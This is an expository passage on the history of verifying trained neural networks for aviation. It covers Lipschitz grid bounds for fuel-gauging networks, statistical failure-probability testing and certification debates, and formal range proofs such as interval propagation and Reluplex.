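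The simple version of this idea gives much looser bounds than necessary. Suppose the table and the network both rise by 2 kilograms per centimetre of fuel height, and the grid points are 5 centimetres apart. A bound based only on these two rates has to allow for one function rising while the other falls, so its margin is (2 + 2) × 5/2 = 10 kilograms around the mean error. But a network trained to copy the table will usually rise where the table rises.

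Zakrzewski therefore compared slopes as well as values. At each grid point, the engineer computes the gradient of the network (the list of its slopes in each input direction) from the weights, and the gradient of the table from differences between neighbouring entries. Subtracting the two gives the gradient of the error. A second kind of Lipschitz constant, K′, then limits how fast a gradient can change. The error within a cell is at least

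ē + G_min·D_max − ½(K′_f + K′_φ)·S

and at most

ē + G_max·D_max + ½(K′_f + K′_φ)·S.

Here ē is the mean error at the corners. G_min and G_max are bounds on the slope of the error, measured from a corner towards the inside of the cell. S = ½(Δ_1² + … + Δ_n²) is the largest possible average squared distance from a point in the cell to its corners. As before, the engineer takes the lowest and highest bounds over all cells. If both lie within the tolerance, the error check holds on the whole domain.

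In the fuel example, suppose that the slopes of the network and the table differ by no more than 0.1 kilograms per centimetre at the two grid points. Interpolation between two table entries gives a straight line, so the table's gradient is constant within the cell and K′_φ = 0. If K′_f = 0.01, the margin is 0.1 × 2.5 + ½ × 0.01 × 12.5, or about 0.31 kilograms. The cruder method would need a grid 32 times as fine, with points about 0.16 centimetres apart, to achieve the same margin.

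The constant for the network's gradient again comes from the weights:

K′_f = c·√(Σ_i (Σ_k |v_k·w_ki|·‖w_k‖)²),

where w_ki is the weight from input i to unit k, and c is the largest absolute second derivative of the activation function. It is about 0.096 for the logistic function and 0.77 for the hyperbolic tangent. For the table, the engineer computes K′_φ separately in each cell. An interpolated table has kinks where two cells meet, so its gradient can jump there. For this reason, the test grid has to coincide with the table's own grid or subdivide it.

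A relu network has kinks too. The slope of the example network jumps from 0 to 1000 at x = 0.52, so no finite K′ limits how fast its gradient changes, and the tighter error bounds don't apply. In 2017, Bunel and colleagues described the method as requiring twice-differentiable networks. The tighter error bounds do require this, but the bounds on the output and the cruder bound on the error need only K. Working without second derivatives requires a finer grid. With the reference φ(x) = 0 and a tolerance of 0.1, for example, an engineer could check the example network on a grid with a step of 0.0002, which has 5,001 points.

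### Noisy sensors

Replacing a table is the easier of two cases in the patent. In the harder case, the network estimates the amount of fuel from sensor readings, such as pressure, temperature, acceleration and the travel time of ultrasonic pulses. Several sensors respond to the same fuel, so their readings are correlated, and some combinations of values can't occur even though each value is within its sensor's range. The readings are also noisy, so the best estimate for a given set of readings is hard to determine.

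Zakrzewski dealt with both problems by placing the grid over the physical state of the tank instead of the readings. The components of this state x, such as attitude, fuel height and temperature, can vary independently, so their domain is a box. A simulation supplies ψ(x), the readings that noise-free sensors would produce in that state, and φ(x), the true amount of fuel. The engineer then checks F(x) = f(ψ(x)) against φ(x) with the same cell-by-cell procedure. The Lipschitz constant of F is at most K_f·K_ψ, the product of the constants of the network and the sensor model.

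Sensor noise adds a further margin. If each sensor reading can be off by at most a known amount, the combined size of the errors, ‖ζ‖, has a maximum, ζ_max, and the noise changes the output by at most K_f·ζ_max. For example, four sensors that can each be off by 0.01 have ζ_max = √(4 × 0.01²) = 0.02, so a network with K_f = 50 gets an extra margin of 1 on both sides. A finer grid shrinks the other margins but not this one. The noise margin covers the worst case, in which all the sensors err by the full amount and in the most harmful direction.

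The guarantee depends on the simulation. If the simulated sensors differ from the real ones, the engineer can widen the assumed noise limits to cover the difference, which loosens the bounds. Zakrzewski added that a regulator might need to certify the simulation and the physical sensors along with the network. Wider noise limits do not help if φ itself is wrong, for example because the model uses the wrong tank shape.

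### Polynomial networks and a tool for the FAA

Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended the approach to networks whose units compute polynomials. These networks were also meant to replace look-up tables, this time in flight control. The paper covers networks with several layers and again uses Lipschitz constants to bound the output and the error for all possible inputs.

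The choice of domain matters more for polynomials. The slope of an S-shaped unit is bounded over all inputs, but the slope of a polynomial is generally unbounded. For example, the slope of x³ is at most 3 on the interval from 0 to 1 and at most 300 on the interval from 0 to 10. A Lipschitz constant therefore exists only once the engineer has fixed the input box, and a box larger than necessary makes the constant much larger. With several layers, the engineer also needs to know how large one layer's outputs can become before calculating a bound on the slope of the next.

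The methods were the basis of a software tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was qualifying for use on safety-critical flight-control networks. Qualification means that a regulator accepts a tool's results as evidence without requiring someone to repeat the work by hand. It is unclear whether the FAA completed the process. Still, the method had been developed beyond a patent, and a regulator was at least considering mathematical bounds as evidence about a network.

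Zakrzewski's comparison with tables left open how to certify networks in general. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, a talk on more recent work, the speakers describe existing certification standards as often insufficient or inapplicable for machine learning. They also say that accurately describing the conditions under which a network will operate is a central challenge. Zakrzewski could avoid much of that difficulty because the table already specified limits for every input.

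### How the grid grows

If the range of each of n inputs is divided into N intervals, the grid has (N + 1)^n points. In *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, Zakrzewski (2004) calculated how long it would take to test every point on a computer that can evaluate the network and its reference 20 million times a second. With N = 20, which Zakrzewski calls rather coarse, a network with 5 inputs needs 4.08 million points. With 10 inputs, it needs 1.67 × 10^13 points, which would take just under ten days. With 20 inputs, it needs 2.78 × 10^26 points, which would take over 400 billion years.

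These figures leave out the quality of the Lipschitz constant. If the constant is four times too large, as the formula's result was for the example network, the range check needs a grid four times as fine along every axis to reach the same margin. The following times assume the same computer:

| Inputs | Points with N = 20 | Time | Points with N = 80 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,261 | under 1 millisecond | 531,441 | 0.03 seconds |
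| 5 | 4.08 million | 0.2 seconds | 3.49 billion | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 1.67 × 10^13 | just under 10 days | 1.22 × 10^19 | 19,000 years |

A loose Lipschitz constant is a nuisance with three or five inputs, but with ten it can make the check impossible. More inputs also make each cell wider from corner to corner. For cells with sides of 0.05, D_max is 0.025 with one input, 0.076 with five and 0.11 with ten, so even with the same K, the engineer needs a smaller step to keep the same margin. Additional layers tend to make the constant looser, because the simplest Lipschitz constant for a deep network is the product of its layers' constants. If each of five layers has a constant twice as large as necessary, the product is 32 times too large.

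The growth in the number of test points was less of an obstacle for the original task. The patent's example of a fuel table has three inputs, and even with 1,000 intervals per input, the run would take about 50 seconds. A look-up table has an entry at every node of its grid, so if the table is small enough to store, a computer can usually run the network at every entry, although a large Lipschitz constant may require extra points in between. The growth becomes prohibitive when there are too many inputs for a table to be practical, which is also when a compact network would be most useful.

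Fuel gauging was moving toward networks with more inputs. According to the patent *Liquid gauging apparatus using a time delay neural network*, while an aircraft is changing its attitude, the sensor readings at a single instant do not uniquely determine the state of the fuel, so the estimate can get worse. A time-delay network also receives earlier readings. If it uses the current and three earlier readings from each of five sensors, it has 20 inputs. Zakrzewski concluded that the grid method was practical only for time-delay networks with very few delays on a few signals, and proposed random test points for the rest.

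## Random test points and failure probabilities, 2003–2004

In a provisional patent application of March 2003, Zakrzewski proposed random test points for networks with too many inputs for a grid. The number of points needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but the method supports a weaker claim than a grid with a Lipschitz constant, which can show that the output never leaves its limits. Random points can show only, with confidence 1 − δ, that the probability of the output leaving its limits is below some small number ε. Zakrzewski (2004) presented the method in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* and judged it a workable alternative on the computers of the day.

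### The procedure

1. Set limits M_lo and M_up for a range check or an error check.
2. Choose an input distribution, the probability law that will supply the test points. If nothing is known about which inputs are more common, use a uniform distribution over the box of permitted inputs.
3. Choose ε and δ, and calculate the number of points M from them.
4. Draw M points independently and run the check at each one.
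5. Accept the network only if every point passes.

The *failure probability* p is the chance that a point from the input distribution lies in the failure set. A finite sample can't prove that the failure set is empty, so the engineer can only show that p is probably small. Fischer calculated a failure probability for networks in 1997, but that calculation depended on accurate error bars, whereas Zakrzewski's method only counts failures.

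After a failure, the engineer can retrain the network or widen the limits to include the worst error found so far. The old points are certain to pass the widened limits, so the engineer should draw new points to test them.

A computer draws the points with a pseudorandom number generator, a formula whose output looks random but eventually repeats. Zakrzewski warned that the generator must have a long enough cycle. Twenty billion points with 20 inputs each require 400 billion numbers, but a generator with only 2^32 internal states repeats after at most about 4.3 billion. After that, the engineer could be retesting the same points.

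### How many points are enough

Suppose the failure probability is at least ε. A single random point then avoids the failure set with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and M independent points all avoid it with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^M. The engineer wants this to be no more than δ:

(1 − ε)^M ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives

M ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε.

This is the *zero-failure bound*. The approximation on the right is slightly larger than the exact value, so it is safe to use. For example, if at least 1 per cent of the marbles in a bag are red and you draw a marble 299 times, putting it back each time, the chance of never drawing a red one is less than 5 per cent. An engineer whose network passes at 299 random points can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the network's failure probability is below 1 per cent.

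Zakrzewski compared this with a more general result, the Chernoff bound. (Statisticians usually call the form used here Hoeffding's inequality.) If p̂ is the fraction of test points that fail, the probability that p exceeds p̂ by ε or more is at most exp(−2Mε²). Keeping this below δ requires

M ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

Because this formula contains ε² rather than ε, a tenfold reduction in ε multiplies the number of points by 100 instead of 10. The times in the following table assume that one evaluation of the network and its reference takes one microsecond, which Zakrzewski called rather optimistic:

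| ε and δ | Points, zero-failure bound | Time | Points, Chernoff bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 6,908 | 7 milliseconds | 3.45 million | 3.5 seconds |
| 10^-6 | 1.38 × 10^7 | 14 seconds | 6.91 × 10^12 | 80 days |
| 10^-9 | 2.07 × 10^10 | under 6 hours | about 10^19 | about 317,000 years |

Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity from random samples, normally need four times as many samples to halve the error. The zero-failure bound needs only twice as many. The difference arises because the Chernoff bound has to hold for any observed failure rate, including rates near one half, where random variation is much greater than it is near zero. Zakrzewski could use a bound that applies only when no point fails, because a network with many failures would be rejected anyway.

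Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra points. Reducing δ from 10^-5 to 10^-10 only doubles the number of points under either bound, because each bound depends on the logarithm of δ.

The patent application also allows an engineer to accept some components after a few failures, for example when a later filter would remove an isolated wrong output. This takes more test points. At 95 per cent confidence, allowing one failure instead of none raises the number needed from about 3/ε to 4.7/ε.

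### The example network at random points

The example network fails on the interval from 0.521 to 0.529, so a uniformly sampled point lands in the failure set with probability p = 0.008. The probability that M points all miss it is 0.992^M, which is 45 per cent for 100 points and about 0.03 per cent for 1,000. The regular grid of 101 points always missed the spike, but 100 random points hit it slightly more than half the time, wherever it is.

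The network's failure probability is 0.8 per cent, so it still has a 9 per cent chance of passing a test at 299 random points. If it passed, the engineer would correctly state that its failure probability is below 1 per cent, even though its output can reach 5 when the limit is 1. A small failure probability doesn't limit how bad a failure can be, and a particular input may still cause one every time.

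If the spike were a thousand times narrower, 1,000 random points would miss it 99.2 per cent of the time, but the grid method could not wrongly certify such a network.

### Why the number of inputs drops out

The derivation of the zero-failure bound uses only the probability that a test point falls in the failure set, so the bound holds regardless of the number of inputs, the shape of the failure set or the design of the network. Zakrzewski gives the example of a network with 200 inputs, which needs no more test points than a network with two, although each evaluation will take longer.

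This independence holds for a fixed probability, but regions with the same probability can be very different. Suppose a network fails whenever every input is in the upper half of its range. With two inputs, a uniformly random point has a 1 in 4 chance of causing a failure. With 20 inputs, the probability is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, and with 50 it is about 10^-15. Even 20 billion random points would then have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding the failure, though the failure region spans half the range of every input. The statistical claim would still be correct, because uniformly random inputs almost never fall in that region. But inputs in operation are rarely uniformly random, and on an aircraft several readings may well be high together.

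### What the confidence level means

Confidence describes the test procedure. A network whose true failure probability is ε or more has at most a δ chance of passing. It does not follow that a network that has passed has at most a δ chance of having a failure probability that high.

If a company trains 1,000 networks, each with a failure probability just above 1 per cent, and tests each one at 299 points, about 50 will pass by luck. Each of these will receive a certificate stating with 95 per cent confidence that its failure probability is below 1 per cent, and all 50 certificates will be wrong. In general, the share of certificates that are wrong depends on how many of the tested networks are bad, which cannot be determined from the test.

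Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an inadequate network passes. In the patent application's flowchart, a network that fails verification is adjusted and tested again. If a team tries ten inadequate networks in a row, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. With a δ of 10^-9, the chance over ten attempts is still only about 10^-8.

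### The Bayesian version

To turn test results into a probability that the network is bad, an engineer needs a prior distribution, which expresses how likely each value of p seemed before the test. Zakrzewski started with a uniform prior, under which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The calculation is short:

- The chance of M passes is the average of (1 − p)^M over all p from 0 to 1, which is 1/(M + 1).
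- By Bayes' theorem, the density of p after M passes is (M + 1)(1 − p)^M.
- The mean of this density is 1/(M + 2).
- The chance that p is still ε or more is (1 − ε)^(M+1).

The mean is also the probability that the next random input will fail. After 100 passes it is 1/102, or about 1 per cent, and reaching 10^-9 takes about a billion passes. The last line is almost the same as the zero-failure bound but requires one fewer test. Under this prior, δ really is the probability that the network's failure probability exceeds ε.

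The uniform prior is pessimistic, because it makes a trained network as likely to fail on 95 per cent of inputs as on 5 per cent. Zakrzewski also tried priors that rule out all failure probabilities above some value α and treat the rest as equally likely. These always gave an expected failure probability below 1/(M + 2), so within this family the uniform prior requires the most tests.

Other priors can require more tests. An engineer with firm evidence that similar networks fail about once in 1,000 inputs would still expect roughly that rate after 5,000 passes, whereas the uniform prior gives 1 in 5,002. Zakrzewski acknowledged that an analyst could skew the result through the choice of prior. In particular, if the prior assigns zero probability to a range of failure probabilities, that range stays ruled out however many tests fail. Zakrzewski argued in defence that choosing a prior is a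 modelling assumption, and that engineers rely on models in all their analyses.

### Dependence on the input distribution

Suppose an aircraft spends half its time with x spread evenly between 0.52 and 0.53, and the other half elsewhere in the domain. The example network will fail on 40 per cent of its inputs in service, whereas uniform sampling gives a failure probability of 0.8 per cent. Both figures are correct, because a failure probability depends on the input distribution.

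Zakrzewski replied that every statistical reliability calculation for aircraft certification needs assumptions of this kind. When engineers know how often the aircraft enters each part of its operating range, they should draw the test points in the same proportions. The formulas for M do not change.

An engineer who knows the operational distribution only roughly can still bound the failure probability. If no input is more than c times as dense in operation as in the test, the failure probability in operation is at most c times that in the test. In the example, inputs between 0.52 and 0.53 are 50 times as dense in operation, and 50 × 0.008 gives the 40 per cent above. With a factor of 50, the engineer needs 50 times as many test points to guarantee an operational failure probability of 10^-9. The bound helps with moderate errors in the assumed distribution, but not with inputs that the test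 distribution leaves out.

A control system makes the input distribution harder to specify, because the network's outputs affect its later inputs. Zakrzewski suggested simulating the complete system and treating each simulated run as one test point. This can also handle recurrent networks, whose output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. The engineer only has to judge whether the whole run succeeded and doesn't need a reference value at every moment, which is useful in control problems where nobody knows the ideal output. However, each test takes much longer than a microsecond, and Zakrzewski conceded that the total testing time may become impractical.

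### From evaluations to flight hours

Civil aviation commonly requires that the probability of a catastrophic failure be below 10^-9 per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed why such a low limit makes sense. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime.

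A network that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 evaluations an hour. If a single wrong output counts as a failure, the requirement per evaluation is

ε = 10^-9 / 36,000 = 2.78 × 10^-14.

The patent application gives ε as 2.78 × 10^-13 per evaluation, which is ten times too high. With the correct value of 2.78 × 10^-14 and δ = 10^-9, the zero-failure bound gives M = 7.5 × 10^14 points. At a microsecond per point, testing takes about 24 years on one processor, or about nine days on 1,000. With an ε of 10^-9 per evaluation, it takes under six hours on one processor.

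Dividing by 36,000 is safe even if failures come in clusters, because the chance of at least one failure in an hour can't exceed the sum of the chances for all the evaluations in that hour. Clusters matter when an engineer wants a more lenient requirement. Zakrzewski pointed out that filters often remove a single wrong output, so the system might fail only after three wrong outputs in a row. If wrong outputs were independent, each evaluation could have a failure probability of up to 3.03 × 10^-5, the cube root of 2.78 × 10^-14. (The patent application gives 6.52 × 10^-5 because of the earlier slip.) Fewer than 700,000 test points would then be enough, and running them takes under a second.

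But the inputs of an aircraft system change gradually, so consecutive outputs aren't independent. Suppose the input of the example network rises steadily from 0 to 1 over an hour. During that hour it spends 29 seconds inside the failure set, and the network produces 288 wrong outputs in a row. A filter that waits for three wrong outputs therefore gives almost no protection, although under the independence assumption three consecutive failures would begin only about once in 54 hours.

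Zakrzewski recognised this and recommended modelling the filters before and after the network, as well as how the inputs depend on each other over time. Engineers could also set stricter requirements for large errors than for small ones, since a large error may cause a system failure sooner. These steps would make the requirement more realistic, but they add assumptions that the random test doesn't check.

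### Why testing was thought unable to show ultra-high reliability

Ten years before Zakrzewski's application, two papers had argued that no practical amount of testing could establish failure rates this low for software. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission, which means an average time to failure of about 10^10 hours. Engineers would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies in parallel for 114 years, to expect to see one failure.

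Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates of six experimental programs as programmers removed their faults. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, its total test time was 22 times its estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often. Retraining a neural network to repair a fault can change its output at any input, so the engineer has to restart the count of passes from zero.

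Another possibility is to build three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in 10^12 executions. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. Some inputs are harder than others, and separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Proving that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving the reliability of a single program.

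Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. If a program has run for t_0 hours without failure and the observer had no useful prior knowledge, the chance that it survives another t hours is t_0/(t_0 + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has, so an observer needs to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million must essentially have believed before testing that the program would survive that long.

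These results are compatible with Zakrzewski's numbers. Butler and Finelli assumed that testing a flight-control system takes as long as operating it, or a tenth of a second per input. A trained feedforward network has no memory of earlier inputs, so a computer can test it at unrelated points as fast as it can calculate the outputs. At a microsecond per test, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected 11 years to the first failure instead of 1.14 million. They allowed for this kind of exception, giving the example of a system that receives one input a month but can be tested in a tenth of a second, which would need only 16 days of testing. They excluded such slow systems because they were concerned with real-time control, and warned that deciding whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

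Faster computers have since made long simulated tests more practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but observe that other doubts then limit confidence, such as whether the test software and test oracle can be trusted. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the simulation contains an error that hides a dangerous failure, an engineer can't justify more than 99.9 per cent confidence in the result, even if the zero-failure bound was calculated with a δ of 10^-9. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, which other writers had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

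### Would a regulator accept random tests?

Zakrzewski expected resistance, because deterministic verification had long been a principle of software certification. The patent application contains three replies. One is that the industry already relies on random simulation for some algorithms. For example, engineers may be unable to prove that a control policy stored in a look-up table is optimal, so they test it in many random simulations of the aircraft.

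Another argument is that a network that estimates fuel acts as a virtual sensor, so its occasional errors resemble measurement noise, and regulators already accept statistical analysis of sensors. This comparison is weaker because random noise varies between readings and between aircraft, while a fixed network makes the same error whenever the same input occurs, on every aircraft that carries it. A second copy of the network would make the same error, so it gives no protection.

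The remaining reply is that the reference model, a simulation of a fuel tank, only approximates the real tank. Engineers often describe the difference statistically. Even a deterministic proof that the network matches the simulation would not remove this uncertainty, so Zakrzewski argued that an extra failure probability of 10^-9 changes only the amount of uncertainty. That is reasonable if the extra probability is really that small, which again depends on sampling from the right distribution.

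Random testing already has a recognised place outside aviation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Littlewood and Strigini write that the aviation software standard DO-178B started from very low required failure probabilities but accepted other evidence because nobody could demonstrate such low probabilities in practice. They considered that evidence insufficient, though some defenders of the standard cited their work in support of it.

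### Current guidance for machine learning in aviation

Statistical evidence has a larger role in the rules that aviation authorities and standards bodies are now writing for trained networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 covers systems that assist a person, and Level 2 covers systems that work with a person as a team. The main challenges EASA lists include ensuring that training and verification data are complete and representative, and that a network is robust and free of unintended behaviour. Representative data gives engineers grounds for applying test results to operation, which is also why Zakrzewski's points had to come from a realistic input distribution. Unintended behaviour is harder to exclude by sampling, as the example network shows.

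The concept paper is not definitive guidance, and EASA says more research is needed in several areas to find efficient and practicable ways of meeting its objectives. The agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, as AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as a general framework that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to particular areas of aviation.

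EASA also expects to draw on a standard being prepared jointly by SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes the approach as performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before installation and then stay fixed, the same restriction that Zakrzewski had adopted. Engineers must also do a conventional analysis of what happens if the function fails. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the working group responsible, still lists the standard as a draft, with publication planned for the end of 2026, and names Radoslaw Zakrzewski as the group's secretary.

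The draft covers functions only up to development assurance level C, which aviation engineers normally assign to functions whose failure would have major effects but not hazardous or catastrophic ones. For major failures, aircraft safety rules commonly allow a probability of up to 10^-5 per flight hour. At ten evaluations a second, this corresponds to 2.78 × 10^-10 per evaluation. Demonstrating this rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 10^10 test points without a failure, or about three hours of testing at a microsecond per point.

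A fuel gauge with a trusted simulation could pass such a test overnight. The test is much harder for a network that works from camera images, such as the visual landing system EASA uses as an example. If the images have to come from real flights at ten images a second, collecting 10^10 of them would take about 300,000 flight hours. Even then the bound would not strictly apply, because consecutive images are nearly alike and so are not independent test points.

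## Proving output ranges over whole regions, from 2010

A range check at test points tests whether f(t_1), …, f(t_m) lie between M_lo and M_up. From 2010, researchers used programs to check whether any input x in the domain D makes f(x) fall below M_lo or rise above M_up. If the program rules out such an input, it has produced a *region proof*, which covers every input in D. If it finds one, the engineer can confirm the failure by running the network once on that input. The program may also run out of time before determining whether such an input exists.

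Zakrzewski's grids had already given bounds for whole domains, but were practical only for networks with few inputs. The newer methods follow the calculation through the network for a whole set of inputs at once, so they need no grid.

### A range proof for a robot arm

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a network that predicts where an industrial robot's hand will be along one axis, given the angles of its six joints. It had three hidden units with the logistic activation function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). They trained it on 141 simulated positions, all within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace, and called it safe if its output stayed within fixed limits for every permitted combination of angles. (Goodfellow and Papernot describe the property in this work as an unchanged class, but the network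 has no classes, and the property is an ordinary range check.)

The network performed well by the usual standards. Pulina and Tacchella repeatedly left out one example, trained on the others and predicted the output for the one left out. The root-mean-square error was 2.4 centimetres and the largest error was 12.3 centimetres.

To prove anything about all inputs, they first had to simplify the logistic function σ, because no algorithm can settle every question about formulas that contain such functions. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so σ rises by at most p/4 when its input rises by p. They rounded each unit's input down to a multiple of p and replaced the exact output with an interval of height p/4 that starts at the value of σ at the rounded input. With p = 0.5, every input from 1 up to 1.5 gets the interval from 0.731 to 0.856, while the true outputs run from 0.731 to 0.818. The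 network's other steps are additions and multiplications, which also work on intervals, so the simplified network's output interval always contains the real output.

The procedure is a loop:

1. Build the simplified network, starting with p = 0.5.
2. Have HySAT, a program that solves systems of arithmetic conditions, look for a box of inputs whose output interval extends beyond the limits.
3. If there is no such box, the real network is safe, and the loop ends.
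4. If there is one, run the real network at the midpoint of the box. An output outside the limits is a real failure, and the loop ends.
5. Otherwise, treat the result as a false alarm, divide p by 1.1 and start again.

Step 4 is a check at a single test point, but the solver has chosen the point because it looks dangerous.

With limits of ±0.35 metres, the loop found a real failure in 1.95 seconds and eight rounds. It also found failures at ±0.45 and ±0.55 metres. It proved the network safe at ±0.575 metres, in 6.16 seconds and 11 rounds. The guaranteed range was therefore 64 per cent wider than the one Pulina and Tacchella wanted.

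The leave-one-out test had underestimated how wrong the network could be. At the input for one false alarm, the network placed the hand at 0.484 metres, but the simulator placed it at 0.17 metres. This error of 31 centimetres is two and a half times the largest error in that test. After Pulina and Tacchella added this input and the simulator's answer to the training data and retrained the network, they could prove a range of ±0.4 metres. For ten comparison networks, each trained with one random extra example instead, the proven ranges were between ±0.47 and ±0.6 metres. Retraining did not always help, and sometimes the tool could no longer prove limits that it had proved before.

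Finer approximations took much longer to check. For a network with three hidden units, HySAT proved limits of ±0.65 metres in 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and 27 hours with p = 0.005. The loop therefore starts with a coarse approximation and refines it only after a false alarm.

Pulina and Tacchella believed they were the first to apply formal verification to a learned function of this kind, and the survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls their paper the seminal contribution. Zakrzewski's bounds came earlier, but Pulina and Tacchella's method could also produce a counterexample when a limit did not hold.

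A 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, objects that the network was tiny even compared with those in beginners' tutorials, and that anyone who needs an output to stay in range can clamp it. But clamping would have hidden the robot arm's error by changing the output from 0.484 to 0.35, when the right answer was 0.17. A range proof on the unclamped output is more useful for diagnosis, because a failed proof can lead the engineer to inputs where the network is badly wrong.

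### Intervals on the example network

Interval propagation, the simplest way to follow a set of inputs through a network, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every quantity. Adding two intervals means adding their lower limits and adding their upper limits. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the two limits. Because relu never decreases, applying it to each limit gives the new limits.

When x lies in [0, 1] in the example network, relu(x − 0.52) lies in [0, 0.48], relu(x − 0.525) in [0, 0.475] and relu(x − 0.53) in [0, 0.47]. Multiplying by the weights 1000, −2000 and 1000 gives [0, 480], [−950, 0] and [0, 470], and adding these intervals gives [−950, 950]. When x lies in [0.5, 0.55], the same calculation gives [−50, 50].

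Both results are *sound*, meaning that the true outputs lie inside the interval, but neither shows whether the output can leave [−1, 1]. The calculation is loose because it bounds the three terms separately, even though they share the same x. The upper limit of 950 combines the first and third terms at x = 1 with the second term at x = 0.

Narrower input intervals give tighter output bounds. To the left of the spike, all three units are off, so the interval [0, 0.52] gives an output of exactly 0. To the right, an interval of width w gives [−2000w, 2000w], so certifying the limits requires intervals no wider than 0.0005, and covering 0.53 to 1 takes 940 of them. Like Zakrzewski's formula, which required the same spacing, this method does not account for the cancellation between the weights.

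Intervals can also prove a failure. For x in [0.5245, 0.525], the output interval is [4.5, 5], which lies entirely above the limit, so every such x breaks it.

An exact answer comes from treating each unit as either on or off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, whose largest and smallest values are easy to find. Three units have eight on/off combinations, but only four can occur here:

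| Inputs | Units that are on | Output | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.52 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.52 to 0.525 | first | 1000x − 520 | 0 to 5 |
| 0.525 to 0.53 | first and second | 530 − 1000x | 0 to 5 |
| 0.53 to 1 | all three | 0 | 0 |

The exact range is [0, 5], which exposes the violation that grids of 21 and 101 points missed. Unlike a grid check, the calculation finds the spike regardless of its position or width.

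### Reluplex

A network with 300 relu units has 2^300 on/off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, so checking them all is impossible in practice. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that tries to determine whether a property holds while fixing the on/off state of as few units as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to find values that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds.

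Reluplex represents each unit by two variables, z for the value before relu and a for the value after it. The weights then give linear equations between these variables, and the limits on the input and output become limits on variables. The search starts with values that may violate some of the limits or some of the conditions a = relu(z), and repairs the violations one at a time.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose equations are z_1 = x, z_2 = −x and y = a_1 + a_2. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero, so y is too small. The algorithm raises y to 0.5, which breaks the last equation, and repairs it by setting a_1 = 0.5. Now a_1 no longer equals relu(z_1), so the algorithm sets z_1 to 0.5 as well. The other two equations then require x = 0.5 and z_2 = −0.5. These values satisfy all the constraints,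 so x = 0.5 is such an input. The algorithm found it without treating the on and off states of any unit as separate cases.

Sometimes the repairs keep undoing each other. After five repairs to the same unit, the program *splits* on it, exploring one case with z ≥ 0, where the unit is on, and another with z ≤ 0, where it is off. Each case tightens the limits on other variables. If the new limits show that another unit's z must be positive, that unit is on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the units often settled all the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, this proves that no input of the required kind exists.

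General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on eight simple questions about collision-avoidance networks, each of which had a solution. Reluplex found each solution in 2 to 93 seconds. The best of five other solvers found three, with a limit of four hours per question.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking properties of relu networks is NP-complete. A solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all.

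The proof translates a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not a" as 1 − a. For a clause with terms q_1, q_2 and q_3, it computes

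y = 1 − relu(1 − (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)),

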